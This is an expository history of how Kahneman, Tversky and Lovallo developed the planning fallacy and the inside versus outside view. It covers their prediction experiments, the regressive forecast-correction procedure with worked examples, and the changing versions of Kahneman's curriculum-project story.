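# Origins of the inside view and outside view in Kahneman, Tversky and Lovallo

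## How Kahneman and Tversky arrived at the planning fallacy, 1973 to 1979

The inside view is a way of forecasting a case from its own features, its plan and how one imagines it unfolding. The outside view is a way of forecasting the same case from the outcomes of its reference class, the set of similar cases. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the days for plumbing, tiling and cabinets, and the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took.

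The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) and Amos Tversky (1937–1996), who were both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in the early 1970s. They studied how people judge probabilities and predict quantities under uncertainty. They claimed that people rely on a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well enough but produce errors in a predictable direction. Their 1973 experiments dealt with guesses about strangers' occupations, and a 1974 paper added a remark about plans. They used the term "planning fallacy" in a June 1977 report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which they republished as a journal paper in 1979. The phrases "inside view" and "outside view" came later.

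### Prediction by resemblance

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in some population. If 3% of graduate students study library science, 3% is the sensible estimate for a student about whom nothing else is known. Evidence about the particular student should move the estimate, and better evidence should move it further.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, proposed that people mostly skip this weighing. When asked how likely an outcome is, people judge how closely the evidence resembles a typical instance of that outcome and report the resemblance as a likelihood. Kahneman and Tversky called this shortcut representativeness. It can work because resemblance often goes with likelihood. But neither the base rate nor the reliability of the evidence affects resemblance, so people who predict this way tend to leave both out.

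Their best-known test used a personality sketch of a graduate student, "Tom W." The sketch described him as intelligent but not very creative, fond of order and tidy systems, a dull writer given to corny puns and flashes of science fiction, and short on sympathy for other people. Three groups answered three different questions about nine fields of graduate study:

- 69 people never saw the sketch, and estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students were in each field.
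- 65 people read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to a typical student in each.
- 114 graduate students in psychology read the sketch, learned that a psychologist had written it from projective tests when Tom W. was in high school, and ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them now.

The likelihood rankings matched the similarity rankings almost exactly, with a correlation of .97. They correlated −.65 with the estimated base rates, so people tended to rank fields with fewer estimated students as likelier for Tom W. The first group estimated that 20% of students were in humanities and education and 7% in computer science, which gives odds of about 3 to 1. More than 95% of the psychology students still ranked computer science as the likelier of the two for Tom W.

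The −.65 correlation alone doesn't prove that the students made a mistake. The sketch resembles the stereotype of some small fields, so even someone who weighted it properly would have pushed the correlation down. The rankings are hard to defend because the students let the sketch determine them while considering it nearly worthless as evidence. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how often a first guess based on projective tests would be right, the median answer was 23%. By the first group's estimates, guessing humanities and education every time, without reading any sketch, would have been right about 20% of the time.

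A follow-up varied the expected accuracy. Subjects read five sketches of ninth-grade boys and predicted each boy's later field of study. The experimenters told one group that people like them got about 55% of such cases right, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident (an average probability of .56 for the first choice, against .70), so they had taken the lower figure into account. The lower figure should also have moved their rankings closer to the base rates, but the two groups' average correlations with the base rates were .16 and .13, too close to tell apart. The same subjects did use base rates for "Don", about whom they learned only that he was now a graduate student; the correlation was .74.

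In the other main experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told subjects the base rate. One group of 85 heard that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group of 86 heard that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The experimenters promised a bonus for accuracy.

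By Bayes' rule, the odds that a man is an engineer equal the odds before one reads his description multiplied by a factor for how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. Nobody knows that factor, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when one compares their odds. The odds in the engineer-heavy group should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the odds in the lawyer-heavy group, whatever the description. If the lawyer-heavy group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the engineer-heavy group should give him about 84%.

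The averages were 50% and 55%. The difference is statistically reliable, so subjects can't be said to have wholly ignored the base rate, but it is a small fraction of what the rule requires. The most telling case is "Dick," whose description Kahneman and Tversky wrote to carry no information about his profession (thirty, married, able, well liked by colleagues). The right answers were therefore 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. The same subjects correctly answered 30% and 70% when asked about a man with no description, so a useless description was enough to displace a base rate they could otherwise use.

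People also held on to a description once they had it. In an October 1972 version of *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky reported telling the psychology students that Tom W. was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and asking them to explain this. Only 24% of the students mentioned the obvious explanation, that the projective tests had got him wrong. Most found something in the sketch that could be made to fit, such as his deep moral sense.

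### Plans as chains of events

None of these experiments involved a plan, but Tversky and Kahneman (1973) connected them to planning in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a review of their work that they circulated as a report and published in *Science* in 1974. They drew on experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel, who offered people bets on single and compound events. Most of her subjects would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has a probability of .48, so they chose the worse bet. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the 90% and not lowering their estimate enough.

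A plan has the same structure. To launch a new product on time, a firm needs the design to work, the supplier to deliver, the regulator to approve and so on down the list, and the plan succeeds only if every step does. Each step may be very likely and the whole still improbable. Suppose a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one occurs. With twenty such hazards the figure is 64%. A planner could look at every hazard in turn, rightly judge each one unlikely, and still be badly wrong about the finishing date. (Real hazards are seldom independent. If a strike tends to come together with late deliveries, the chance of at least one delay is lower than this arithmetic gives, though the delays will then tend to pile up.)

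Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people's tendency to overestimate the probability of compound events makes them unduly optimistic about whether a plan will succeed or a project will finish on time. Elsewhere in the review, they noted that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking when its dangers are hard to imagine or don't come to mind. The two points reinforce each other, since people can't include hazards they haven't thought of when they multiply the probabilities.

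### Singular and distributional information

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky divided the information available to a forecaster into two types. Singular information is evidence about the particular case. Distributional information, which they also called base-rate data, describes how outcomes were distributed in similar cases. Their subjects had been neglecting this second type. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. For a doctor predicting how long a patient will live, the patient's age, health and medical history are singular, and the survival statistics for the relevant population are distributional.

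The 1973 paper had used "prior probability" and "base rate" more or less interchangeably, but in 1977 Kahneman and Tversky separated distributional information from the Bayesian prior. A prior is whatever one believed before a given piece of evidence arrived, while information is distributional because of its content, regardless of when one learned it. Suppose a doctor examines a patient, forms an opinion, and only then looks up the survival table. The table is distributional information even though it is the new evidence, and the doctor's prior consists of singular information, namely impressions of this one patient. The difference matters for planning because people usually know their own plan in detail long before they think of looking up anybody else's results.

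Some problems offer almost no distributional information, so the expert has to rely on singular information. Kahneman and Tversky gave the examples of trying to forecast in 1977 the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000, or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They argued that people treat most problems this way, relying on scanty and unreliable details of the case even when good statistics are available. They suggested that this was "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction."

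### The planning fallacy as first stated

Kahneman and Tversky's main illustration was planning. They observed that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even when they have often missed earlier schedules. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate a project's time or cost even when similar past projects are known to have overrun. Knowing about those overruns is what makes the error a fallacy in their sense, since anyone can be wrong about an unfamiliar job.

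Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to what they called the internal approach to prediction, in which the forecaster concentrates on the components of the specific problem. Their example was a building, which will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, unusual weather or similar disturbances. Neglect of base rates alone doesn't explain why forecasts are too short, since someone who ignores how long buildings usually take might guess too high as easily as too low. The argument about compound events explains the direction of the error, because a plan describes one way for things to go right and leaves out most of the many ways for them to go wrong.

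Kahneman and Tversky thought that the safety margin, or "slippage factor", a planner adds to an estimate was rarely large enough, because the planner sets it by adjusting the original estimate, and adjusted estimates stay too close to where they started. They called this effect anchoring, and had shown it with plainly arbitrary numbers. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10, and 45% among people who had seen a 65. The experiment did not involve schedules, but a schedule that somebody has worked out with care is presumably at least as strong an anchor as a number from a wheel.

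The alternative was an external approach, which treats the problem as one of many. The forecaster asks "how long do such projects usually last?" instead of trying to work out how this particular plan might fail. The answer already reflects the strikes and storms, as well as hazards that no planner would have listed, because they happened to the earlier projects. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that distributional information does not guarantee an accurate forecast but gives some protection against completely unrealistic ones.

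Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes explains why planners with relevant experience fail to ask the external question. They held that it could not be the full explanation, because the planning fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. They cited nothing for that claim. Their earlier work gives it some indirect support, since their 1974 review pointed out that rewards for correct answers had failed to remove several of the biases they described. Those rewards, however, were for questions about word frequencies and hospital births, and a one-dollar bonus is a much weaker incentive than a contractor's penalty clause.

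Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that planners see their project as unique. They argued that anything that strengthens this impression, such as detailed knowledge of the project or intense involvement in it, makes distributional information look irrelevant. The people who know most about a project may therefore be the least inclined to compare it with others.

Kahneman and Tversky also thought it plausible that the wording of a question affects how an expert answers it, though they reported no test of this. They suggested that an expert asked what a new product will cost to develop is likely to break the total into components, while one asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the current budget is more likely to recall how far other developments went over theirs. The two questions are equivalent, since either answer can be calculated from the other.

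### The evidence for it in 1977

The 1977 report contains no experiment on planning. Kahneman and Tversky based the claim that people underestimate completion times on common observation of scientists and writers and on one published study, by J. B. Kidd in 1970, of engineers' estimates for repairs at power stations. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, reported that the professional engineers in Kidd's study consistently underestimated completion times for equipment overhauls. They added that teams carried out the overhauls and that the predictions were group judgments, which are often more extreme than those of individuals. In an earlier paper on maintenance work, *The Use of Subjective Probability Estimates in Assessing Project Completion Times*, Kidd and Morgan (1969) found little sign that estimates became more accurate in the period before work started,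 although the planners revised them fairly often.

Kidd's study is useful evidence that professionals make this error in their ordinary work, but it is much weaker evidence for the explanation. Overhauls would finish late if engineers forgot past overhauls, but also if they remembered them and gave the dates their managers wanted to hear. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have had to find out what the engineers were thinking about when they made their estimates, or prompt some of them to think about past overhauls and see whether the estimates changed. Psychologists ran such experiments only later. When Buehler and colleagues searched the psychological literature in the early 1990s, they found little research on the planning fallacy.

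The 1977 account was largely an inference from the experiments on Tom W. and the engineers and lawyers. The inference is reasonable, but those experiments differed considerably from planning. The subjects were guessing strangers' occupations from descriptions supplied by an experimenter, with a base rate that was either printed on the page or easy to estimate. A planner predicts his own work, can influence the outcome, and has to decide which past projects count as similar before there is any base rate to neglect. The 1977 report also proposed a five-step procedure for correcting an expert's forecast, which Kahneman and Tversky described as feasible in their experience but not yet systematically evaluated. The 1979 republication is the usual citation for the idea, and Buehler and colleagues credit the term to that year.

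## The correction proposed in 1977 and 1979

Kahneman and Tversky wanted to correct expert forecasts without discarding the expert's judgment. They thought that the intuitive predictions of knowledgeable people contain much useful information but err in a predictable direction, so they can be adjusted. They described the adjustment as a dialogue between an expert and an analyst, though the expert could play both parts.

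### Why a prediction that matches an impression is too extreme

Their example is an editor who has just read the manuscript of a novel. He thinks it reads like a best-seller, and only one in twenty comparable books published in recent years impressed him more. If asked how many copies it will sell, he will probably name a figure that puts the novel in the top 5% of sales. He has matched the prediction to his impression, giving the novel the same rank in sales that he gave the manuscript.

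The editor would readily admit that book sales are hard to predict, but he does not allow for this in his forecast. If his past impressions had been unrelated to sales, so that manuscripts he disliked sold as well as those he admired, his best guess for every book would be the average for its category. Matching the forecast to his impression would be right only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly. Between these extremes, the best prediction lies somewhere from the average to the value that matches his impression, and it is closer to the average the less predictable sales are. Kahneman and Tversky called such a prediction regressive.

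The name comes from regression toward the mean. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will, on average, do somewhat less well this year, because some of last year's success was luck. People tend to predict as if such firms were equally likely to move toward the average and away from it. Cox and Summers (1987), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, recount an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked graduate psychology students to put a range around the true IQ of someone who had scored 140 on a test. The best estimate is about 128, since a score that high is probably due partly to luck, but 68% of the students centered their range on 140 and another 10% centered it higher. Cox and Summers found the same habit in 31 department-store buyers, who projected sales of handbag styles from one week's figures. The buyers moved their forecasts for the following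 week about 5% of the way toward the average style, when past sales of similar goods implied a move of about 43%.

The right adjustment depends on predictability, which Kahneman and Tversky measured by ρ, the correlation between predictions and outcomes (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the predictions are perfect). Suppose impressions and sales both follow a normal distribution. A manuscript that just makes the top 5% on impressions is then about 1.64 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average impression. The best prediction puts its sales ρ times that many standard deviations above average sales. If ρ is 0.6, that is 0.99 standard deviations, so the editor should expect the novel's sales to rank around the top 16%.

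The same assumptions show how inaccurate matching can be. If the mean squared error from predicting the average for every book is set to 1, matching has an error of 2(1 − ρ) and regressive prediction has an error of 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.4, these are 1.2 and 0.84. Whenever ρ is below 0.5, an editor who matches his predictions to his impressions does worse than one who reads no manuscripts and predicts the average for every book.

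### Choosing the reference class

The first of the procedure's five steps is to choose a reference class. The case has to belong to the class in some meaningful way, and the expert has to know the outcomes of its members or be able to estimate them with reasonable confidence. This is fairly easy for books and films, though the expert will usually think of several candidates. A novel could be grouped with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general.

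Kahneman and Tversky described the choice of reference class as a trade-off. The broadest class gives the best estimate of the distribution because it has the most members, but they may be too varied to compare with the new book. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales could well fall outside the range of the earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that books on the same topic might be the best choice in this case, but they gave no general rule.

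The lack of a rule for choosing the class matters because the choice changes the corrected estimate. Suppose an editor's intuitive estimate is 12,000 copies and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 8,800 if the class average is 4,000, but 10,000 if the editor uses another defensible class that averages 7,000. Predictability can also vary with the class. An editor may be good at predicting that a thriller will outsell a poetry collection but much worse at predicting which of two thrillers will sell more, so a value of ρ estimated for all books would be too high for thrillers alone.

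Some development projects seem to have no reference class because each product is so unlike the others. Kahneman and Tversky's switch from costs to percentage overruns helps here too, since an overrun reflects how realistic the planning was, and planners of all kinds share the same difficulties. If comparable developments overran by 40% on average, the starting forecast for a project with a $10 million budget is $14 million, even if nobody has built anything like it before.

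### Estimating the distribution

Next, the expert describes how outcomes in the class are distributed, giving at least an average and some idea of the spread. For books, the analyst might ask how many copies such books sell on average and what proportion sell more than 15,000. Publishers have these statistics, but in other fields the expert has to piece the distribution together.

Long-range forecasts are especially difficult because the relevant outcomes all lie in the future. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting England's share of the world market in "personalized urban transportation systems" in the year 2000. They proposed first asking how England's market shares would be distributed across various advanced technologies in that year, and then how transportation would compare with the others. The expert could estimate that distribution from England's shares in 1977, adjusted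 for the long-term trend in its trade.

This replaces one forecast with another, and the trend is also a judgment, but it ties the answer to a set of real market shares. When a problem has no usable distribution, such as predicting when a cure for leukemia will be found, there is no average to correct toward.

### The intuitive estimate and its predictability

The expert then makes an intuitive estimate based on the particulars of the case. The analyst expects this estimate to be too extreme and corrects it later.

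Before correcting the intuitive estimate, the expert has to judge how accurately this kind of information predicts this kind of outcome. The analyst can calculate ρ from records of past predictions, if they exist. A statistically trained expert may be able to estimate ρ directly. Kahneman and Tversky offered two indirect methods for everyone else.

One method is to compare the task with others. An editor might feel sure that he predicts book sales better than sportscasters predict the point spread in football games, but less well than weather forecasters predict the temperature two days ahead. An analyst who had calculated ρ for a range of such tasks, from more predictable ones like temperatures to less predictable ones like stock prices, could ask the editor where book sales fall among them.

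The other method is to ask how often the editor would correctly predict which of two novels he is about to publish will sell more. If p is the proportion of pairs he would get right, then τ = 2p − 1 measures his accuracy. It is 0 when he does no better than a coin toss and 1 when he is always right. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that τ could crudely approximate ρ in many situations.

Kahneman and Tversky warned that people find predictability hard to judge. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have foreseen it, which makes ρ look higher than it is. They may also remember mainly the surprises, or mainly the cases in which a strong first impression proved right.

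### The correction, and a check on the shortcut

The last step moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

estimate = average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, books in the category sell 4,000 copies on average and the expert's intuitive estimate is 12,000. The expert expects to order 80% of pairs correctly, so τ = 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. With τ in place of ρ, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. The analyst explains the reasoning, and the expert chooses the new figure, the old one or something in between.

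For two normally distributed variables, ρ = sin(πτ/2). *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces this formula to work by Greiner in 1909. With τ = 0.6, ρ is about 0.81 and the corrected estimate is about 10,470. The shortcut removes 3,200 copies from the expert's intuitive estimate, more than twice the roughly 1,530 that the formula would remove. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, keeping the average at 4,000 and the intuitive estimate at 12,000.

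| Pairs ordered correctly | τ | ρ for normal variables | Estimate using τ | Estimate using ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 5,600 | 6,470 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 7,200 | 8,700 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 8,800 | 10,470 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 10,400 | 11,610 |

Book sales are not normally distributed, because a few titles sell far more than the rest. The formula can still apply if a rescaling, such as taking logarithms, makes them roughly normal. As *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) explains, τ depends only on the order of the values, so a rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. But the resulting ρ is the correlation on the new scale, so the correction should be made on that scale too. If 4,000 is the median sales figure, regressing the logarithm of sales gives an estimate of about 9,730.

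In practice, the expert's guess of 80% may be a larger source of error than the shortcut. If an expert claims 80% but achieves 70%, the correct estimate by the exact formula is about 8,700, close to the 8,800 that the shortcut gives for 80%. The shortcut corrects too much, and an expert who overestimates his foresight corrects too little, so the two errors partly cancel. Kahneman and Tversky did not give this as a reason for using the shortcut.

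### Two objections from the expert

Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to resist the correction and prepared answers to two complaints. An expert might object that the original estimate already allowed for uncertainty, in which case the formula would correct it twice. For example, if an editor's impression was 12,000 but the editor had cautiously estimated 8,800, the formula would lower the estimate again, to 6,880.

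The analyst can check this by asking the editor what proportion of manuscripts in the class would have impressed him more than this one, and what proportion of books in the class sold more than his estimate. If both answers are about 5%, he has matched his estimate to his impression, and the correction applies in full. If he thinks 5% of manuscripts were more impressive but 15% of books sold more than his estimate, he has already moved it part of the way toward the average.

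The other complaint is that regressive forecasts are too conservative. They usually stay near the average and hardly ever predict an unprecedented result, so an editor who follows the procedure will never forecast a record-breaking success. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases in advance only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, and that in most situations the harm from these errors outweighs the benefit.

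Publishing may be one of the exceptions, because a single huge success can pay for many failures, but that doesn't justify inflating the sales forecast. If the editor applies the same ρ and the same average to every manuscript, the correction leaves their ranking unchanged. Besides the corrected forecast, he needs an honest estimate of the chance that his favorite manuscript will do extraordinarily well.

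### Correcting confidence intervals

Kahneman and Tversky also considered the range around a best estimate, which they said can matter more than the estimate itself because decisions often depend on the possibility of extreme outcomes. A publisher who thinks there is one chance in 100 that a textbook will sell fewer than 3,000 copies, and one in 100 that it will sell more than 25,000, has given a 98% confidence interval. If forecasters judged their uncertainty correctly, about 2% of outcomes would fall outside such intervals. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky cited, typically more than 25% did.

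People's intervals missed the true value more often when they knew less about the subject. When Kahneman and Tversky asked for the air distance between New Delhi and Peking, 28% of the intervals missed, compared with 15% for London and Tel Aviv, which are about as far apart. People gave wider intervals for the less familiar pair, but not wide enough. Weather forecasters were an exception. Their intervals for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as they should. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to practice, since forecasters see similar conditions repeatedly and find out soon afterward whether they were right.

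Kahneman and Tversky gave several reasons for the general overconfidence. People pay too little attention to how good their evidence is and too much to whether it is consistent. Subjects who were asked to predict a student's class standing made much the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were far more confident in the prediction from the single B. Experts also tend to assume, without saying so, that conditions will be normal, with no wars or depressions. And people usually settle on a best guess first, which acts as an anchor and pulls the ends of their range toward it. Urging people to widen their ranges had done little good.

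Kahneman and Tversky's more radical remedy was to calculate the range. The publisher finds the interval that contains 90% of sales in the reference class, then multiplies its width by √(1 − ρ²). This is because the predictions account for a share ρ² of the variance in outcomes, leaving 1 − ρ² uncertain, and the width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance.

With ρ = 0.4, the interval for one textbook is 92% as wide as the interval for its class. If 90% of comparable textbooks sell between 2,000 and 22,000 copies, a spread of 20,000, the publisher can justify narrowing the spread only to about 18,400. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found this hard to believe, because a correlation of 0.4 seems large enough to narrow the interval by more than 8%. Halving the width would require a correlation of about 0.87.

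The calculation assumes normal distributions and a linear relationship, and it needs enough data to locate the extremes of the class. Where those conditions fail, Kahneman and Tversky suggested using the class interval as a check. If an expert admits that predictability is low but gives a range much narrower than that of the class, the analyst should propose a range of intermediate width.

Because the correction had not been systematically evaluated, Kahneman and Tversky offered it as a suggestion for better practice rather than an established method. Ten years later, Cox and Summers compared the same regression formula with ten retail buyers and found that the formula's average error was 9% to 16% smaller than the buyers'.

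### The advice in 2003 and 2011

In July 2003 Dan Lovallo and Kahneman presented the correction to business readers in "Delusions of Success", a *Harvard Business Review* article on how optimism undermines executives' decisions. The 1977 version assumes that the expert is mistaken but sincere, whereas an executive may want the venture approved. Bent Flyvbjerg's comment on the article, also titled *Delusions of Success* (2013), praises its account of the outside view but argues that it underrates the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started.

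The formula only partly corrects for deliberately inflated estimates. If a promoter raises the intuitive estimate from 12,000 to 20,000, the corrected figure rises from 8,800 to 13,600, so 60% of the exaggeration remains. A promoter who also chooses the reference class and supplies ρ can keep more of it. The procedure therefore works best when someone with no stake in the project provides those inputs.

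Kahneman's 2011 book changed the starting point. *Beware the 'inside view'*, an excerpt from the book, advises starting with a baseline prediction, the one you would make if you knew only the case's category. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, you start from the average height of women there to guess hers. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you adjust upward. The baseline is the anchor, and its quality depends on the choice of class. Econlib's *outside first* (2015) quotes the book *Superforecasting* recommending the same order, and adds the blunter opinion that most people would forecast better if they ignored the news and used base rates alone, which means setting ρ to zero in the 1977 formula.

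Arithmetically, the starting point makes no difference. Going up from the average of 4,000 by 60% of the gap gives 8,800, and so does coming down from the intuitive estimate of 12,000 by 40% of the gap. Both are the same weighted average, ρ × intuitive estimate + (1 − ρ) × average.

The starting point may matter when people adjust by feel, because they tend to stop too close to it. Suppose a forecaster makes only half the adjustment needed to reach 8,800. Starting from the average, she reaches 6,400, which is too cautious. Starting from the intuitive estimate, she reaches 10,400, which is too extreme but closer to 8,800, because a ρ of 0.6 puts the right answer nearer to the intuitive estimate. The average is the better starting point when ρ is below 0.5, so the advice to begin there makes most sense for those forecasts.

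The contrast with 1977 is also less sharp than it looks, because Kahneman and Tversky had the expert work out the class average before making the intuitive estimate. That estimate could already have shifted toward the average, in which case applying the full formula would overcorrect. The analyst's two questions about proportions would help detect this.

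## The curriculum project and the naming of the two views, 1976 to 2011

Kahneman's usual illustration of the two views was a textbook project he led in Israel in the 1970s. He told the story for thirty years, and some of the details changed. His fullest account is in "The Outside View", a chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

### The story as Kahneman told it in 2011

A few years after he began working with Tversky, Kahneman persuaded officials in the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making. The team he assembled to write it included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert who was then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After meeting every Friday afternoon for about a year, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and taught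 a few sample lessons.

During a discussion of how to estimate uncertain quantities, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the ministry. He collected the answers privately, because a group makes better use of its members' knowledge when they commit to their answers before discussing them. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

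Kahneman then asked Fox whether he knew of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. Fox knew of quite a few, several of them in detail, since this was the period of "new math" and similar reforms. Kahneman asked how much longer those teams had needed once they reached the stage that his and Fox's team was at. After a silence, Fox said that about 40% had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years, or any that had taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skills and resources, Fox rated it slightly below average.

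Fox's written estimate had been similar to everyone else's. He knew how the other teams had fared, but he had not connected this with his forecast until Kahneman asked.

Fox's figures are grimmer than they first appear because 40% of teams never finish. If the successful teams' finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, a team would reach an even chance of having finished its book only after nine and a half years, when five-sixths of the successful teams, or half of all teams, would be done.

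After a few minutes of debate, the team carried on as if nothing had happened. Kahneman wrote that they should have quit that day, since none of them would willingly have put six more years into a project with a 40% chance of failure. The book was ready eight years later, but nobody ever used it. By the time it was finished, Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm.

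Kahneman drew three lessons from the project. He saw at once that there were two very different ways to forecast, which he and Tversky later named the inside view and the outside view. The second lesson was that the team's estimates showed the planning fallacy, because they were close to a best case. He was slower to accept the third, that the team had shown what he called irrational perseverance by continuing the project when the rational choice was to abandon it.

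Kahneman also explained why the estimates were so low. The team had extrapolated from the two chapters they had written, which were easier than the rest, when their commitment was probably at its peak. The more cautious members may have added a few months. Nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed, which slowed the work and stopped it for long stretches.

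He called the accuracy of the outside-view forecast "surely a fluke" and said that the case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds. He was right not to treat a single project as proof of the method. This forecast was also hard to refute, because it allowed for complete failure as well as a finish after seven to ten years, so only a fairly quick success would have counted against it.

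### How the details changed

Thirty years before the book, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) told the story, without naming anyone, in *Variants of Uncertainty*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. The journal *Cognition* published it as *Variants of uncertainty* (1982). Most of the figures in this version differ from the later ones. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a paper on risk taking in organizations, dated the project to 1976 and gave the numbers that Kahneman used from then on. He repeated them to a group of technology executives and scientists in a 2007 talk, *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*.

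| | 1981 report | 1993 paper | 2007 talk | 2011 book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's estimates | 18 months to 3 years | 18 to 30 months | 18 to 30 months | 18 to 30 months |
| Comparable teams that never finished | Most | About 40% | About 40% | About 40% |
| Time taken by the others | 5 to 9 years, median 7 | 7 to 10 years | 7 to 10 years | 7 to 10 years |
| The team's standing | Not given | Slightly below average | Slightly below average | Slightly below average |
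| Outcome | Not given | Finished some 8 years later | Took 8 years, never used | Finished 8 years later, never used |

The estimates by Kahneman's team show the planning fallacy whichever numbers are right. Even in the 1981 version, the team's most pessimistic member expected the project to take three years, while the fastest successful team took five.

The failure rate matters more, because it bears on whether the team should have quit. If most comparable teams failed, this team was unlikely to finish its book by any date. Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper gives inconsistent figures. They reported that about 40% of the teams gave up, then described the forecast as "an even chance of failure". They didn't explain the difference, but they may have raised the figure because the team was slightly below average, or they may just have been rounding.

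The versions also differ on who had the relevant information. In 1981 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that several other participants could have estimated the distribution quite accurately. In the later versions only Fox appears to know anything about other teams. The earlier account makes the neglect of distributional information look more widespread, because several people would have had to overlook it independently.

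The 1981 account also omits that the members wrote down their estimates privately. When someone in the 2007 audience suggested that Fox had perhaps been tactful, Kahneman replied that Fox "really didn't know". The private estimates support him, because Fox might have gone along with his colleagues if he had heard their figures before giving his own.

Kahneman's explanation of why the team carried on also changed. In 1993 he and Lovallo stressed how demoralizing the facts were. The team didn't question the relevance of Fox's statistics but didn't want to draw the embarrassing conclusion, and quietly stopped discussing the forecast. In 2011 Kahneman put more weight on a failure of imagination. The new forecast seemed unreal because the team could not picture how such a manageable project could take so long, and it conflicted with the good progress they had seen. These explanations suggest different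 remedies. Hearing exactly what delayed other teams might help people who can't imagine the delay, but would do less for people who find the forecast too painful to act on.

Kahneman told the 2007 audience that he had repeated the story so many times that he no longer knew whether he remembered the event or the story. This is some reason to prefer the 1981 version where the accounts conflict, though it is the shortest and may leave things out. Fox's figures also came from memory, and Kahneman acknowledged in 2011 that such an informal survey did not meet scientific standards.

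### Two modes of judgment, and their names

Kahneman and Tversky used the story in their 1981 report to illustrate two ways of judging probability. They first separated uncertainty people attribute to the world from uncertainty they attribute to their own ignorance. People think of a football game as uncertain in itself, but someone who is unsure whether Mont Blanc is the tallest mountain in Europe knows that the doubt is only in his own mind.

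They held that people can assess uncertainty about the world in two modes. In the distributional mode, a person treats the case as one of a class and asks how often each outcome occurs in that class. In the singular mode, she considers the case itself and judges how strongly it tends toward one outcome or another.

These modes differ slightly from the two types of information Kahneman and Tversky had described in 1977. Suppose you want to know whether John will be at home tomorrow morning. If he has said he prefers to work at home, you can only judge his propensity to be there, which is the singular mode. If he has often been at home when you called, you can estimate the frequency of such mornings, but you can also conclude that John is the sort of person who stays in. People can therefore use distributional information in the singular mode, to form an impression.

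The mode also affects whether people respect the laws of probability. When you consult past weather to judge the chance of rain on April 12, the chances of rain and no rain obviously must add up to 100%, because every past April day was one or the other. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this rule is less obvious when people weigh conflicting propensities. A planner working in the singular mode could find strong reasons to expect both success and trouble, and never notice that the chances she assigns them are incompatible.

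Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people generally prefer an "inside view" of the process that most directly produces the outcome (the singular mode) to an "outside view" (the distributional mode). They suspected that the distributional mode usually gives more accurate estimates, but they offered the curriculum story as an illustration and reported no test.

In the 1981 report, Kahneman and Tversky put both new terms in quotation marks and credited the conjecture to their 1979 paper. Their 1977 report had described an internal and an external approach. The 1979 paper probably kept that vocabulary, because Buehler and colleagues later summarized it as contrasting an internal and an external perspective. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" therefore most likely first appeared in the 1981 report, though its citation of the 1979 paper leaves open an earlier use there. In their 1993 abstract,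 Kahneman and Lovallo used "inside view" without quotation marks.

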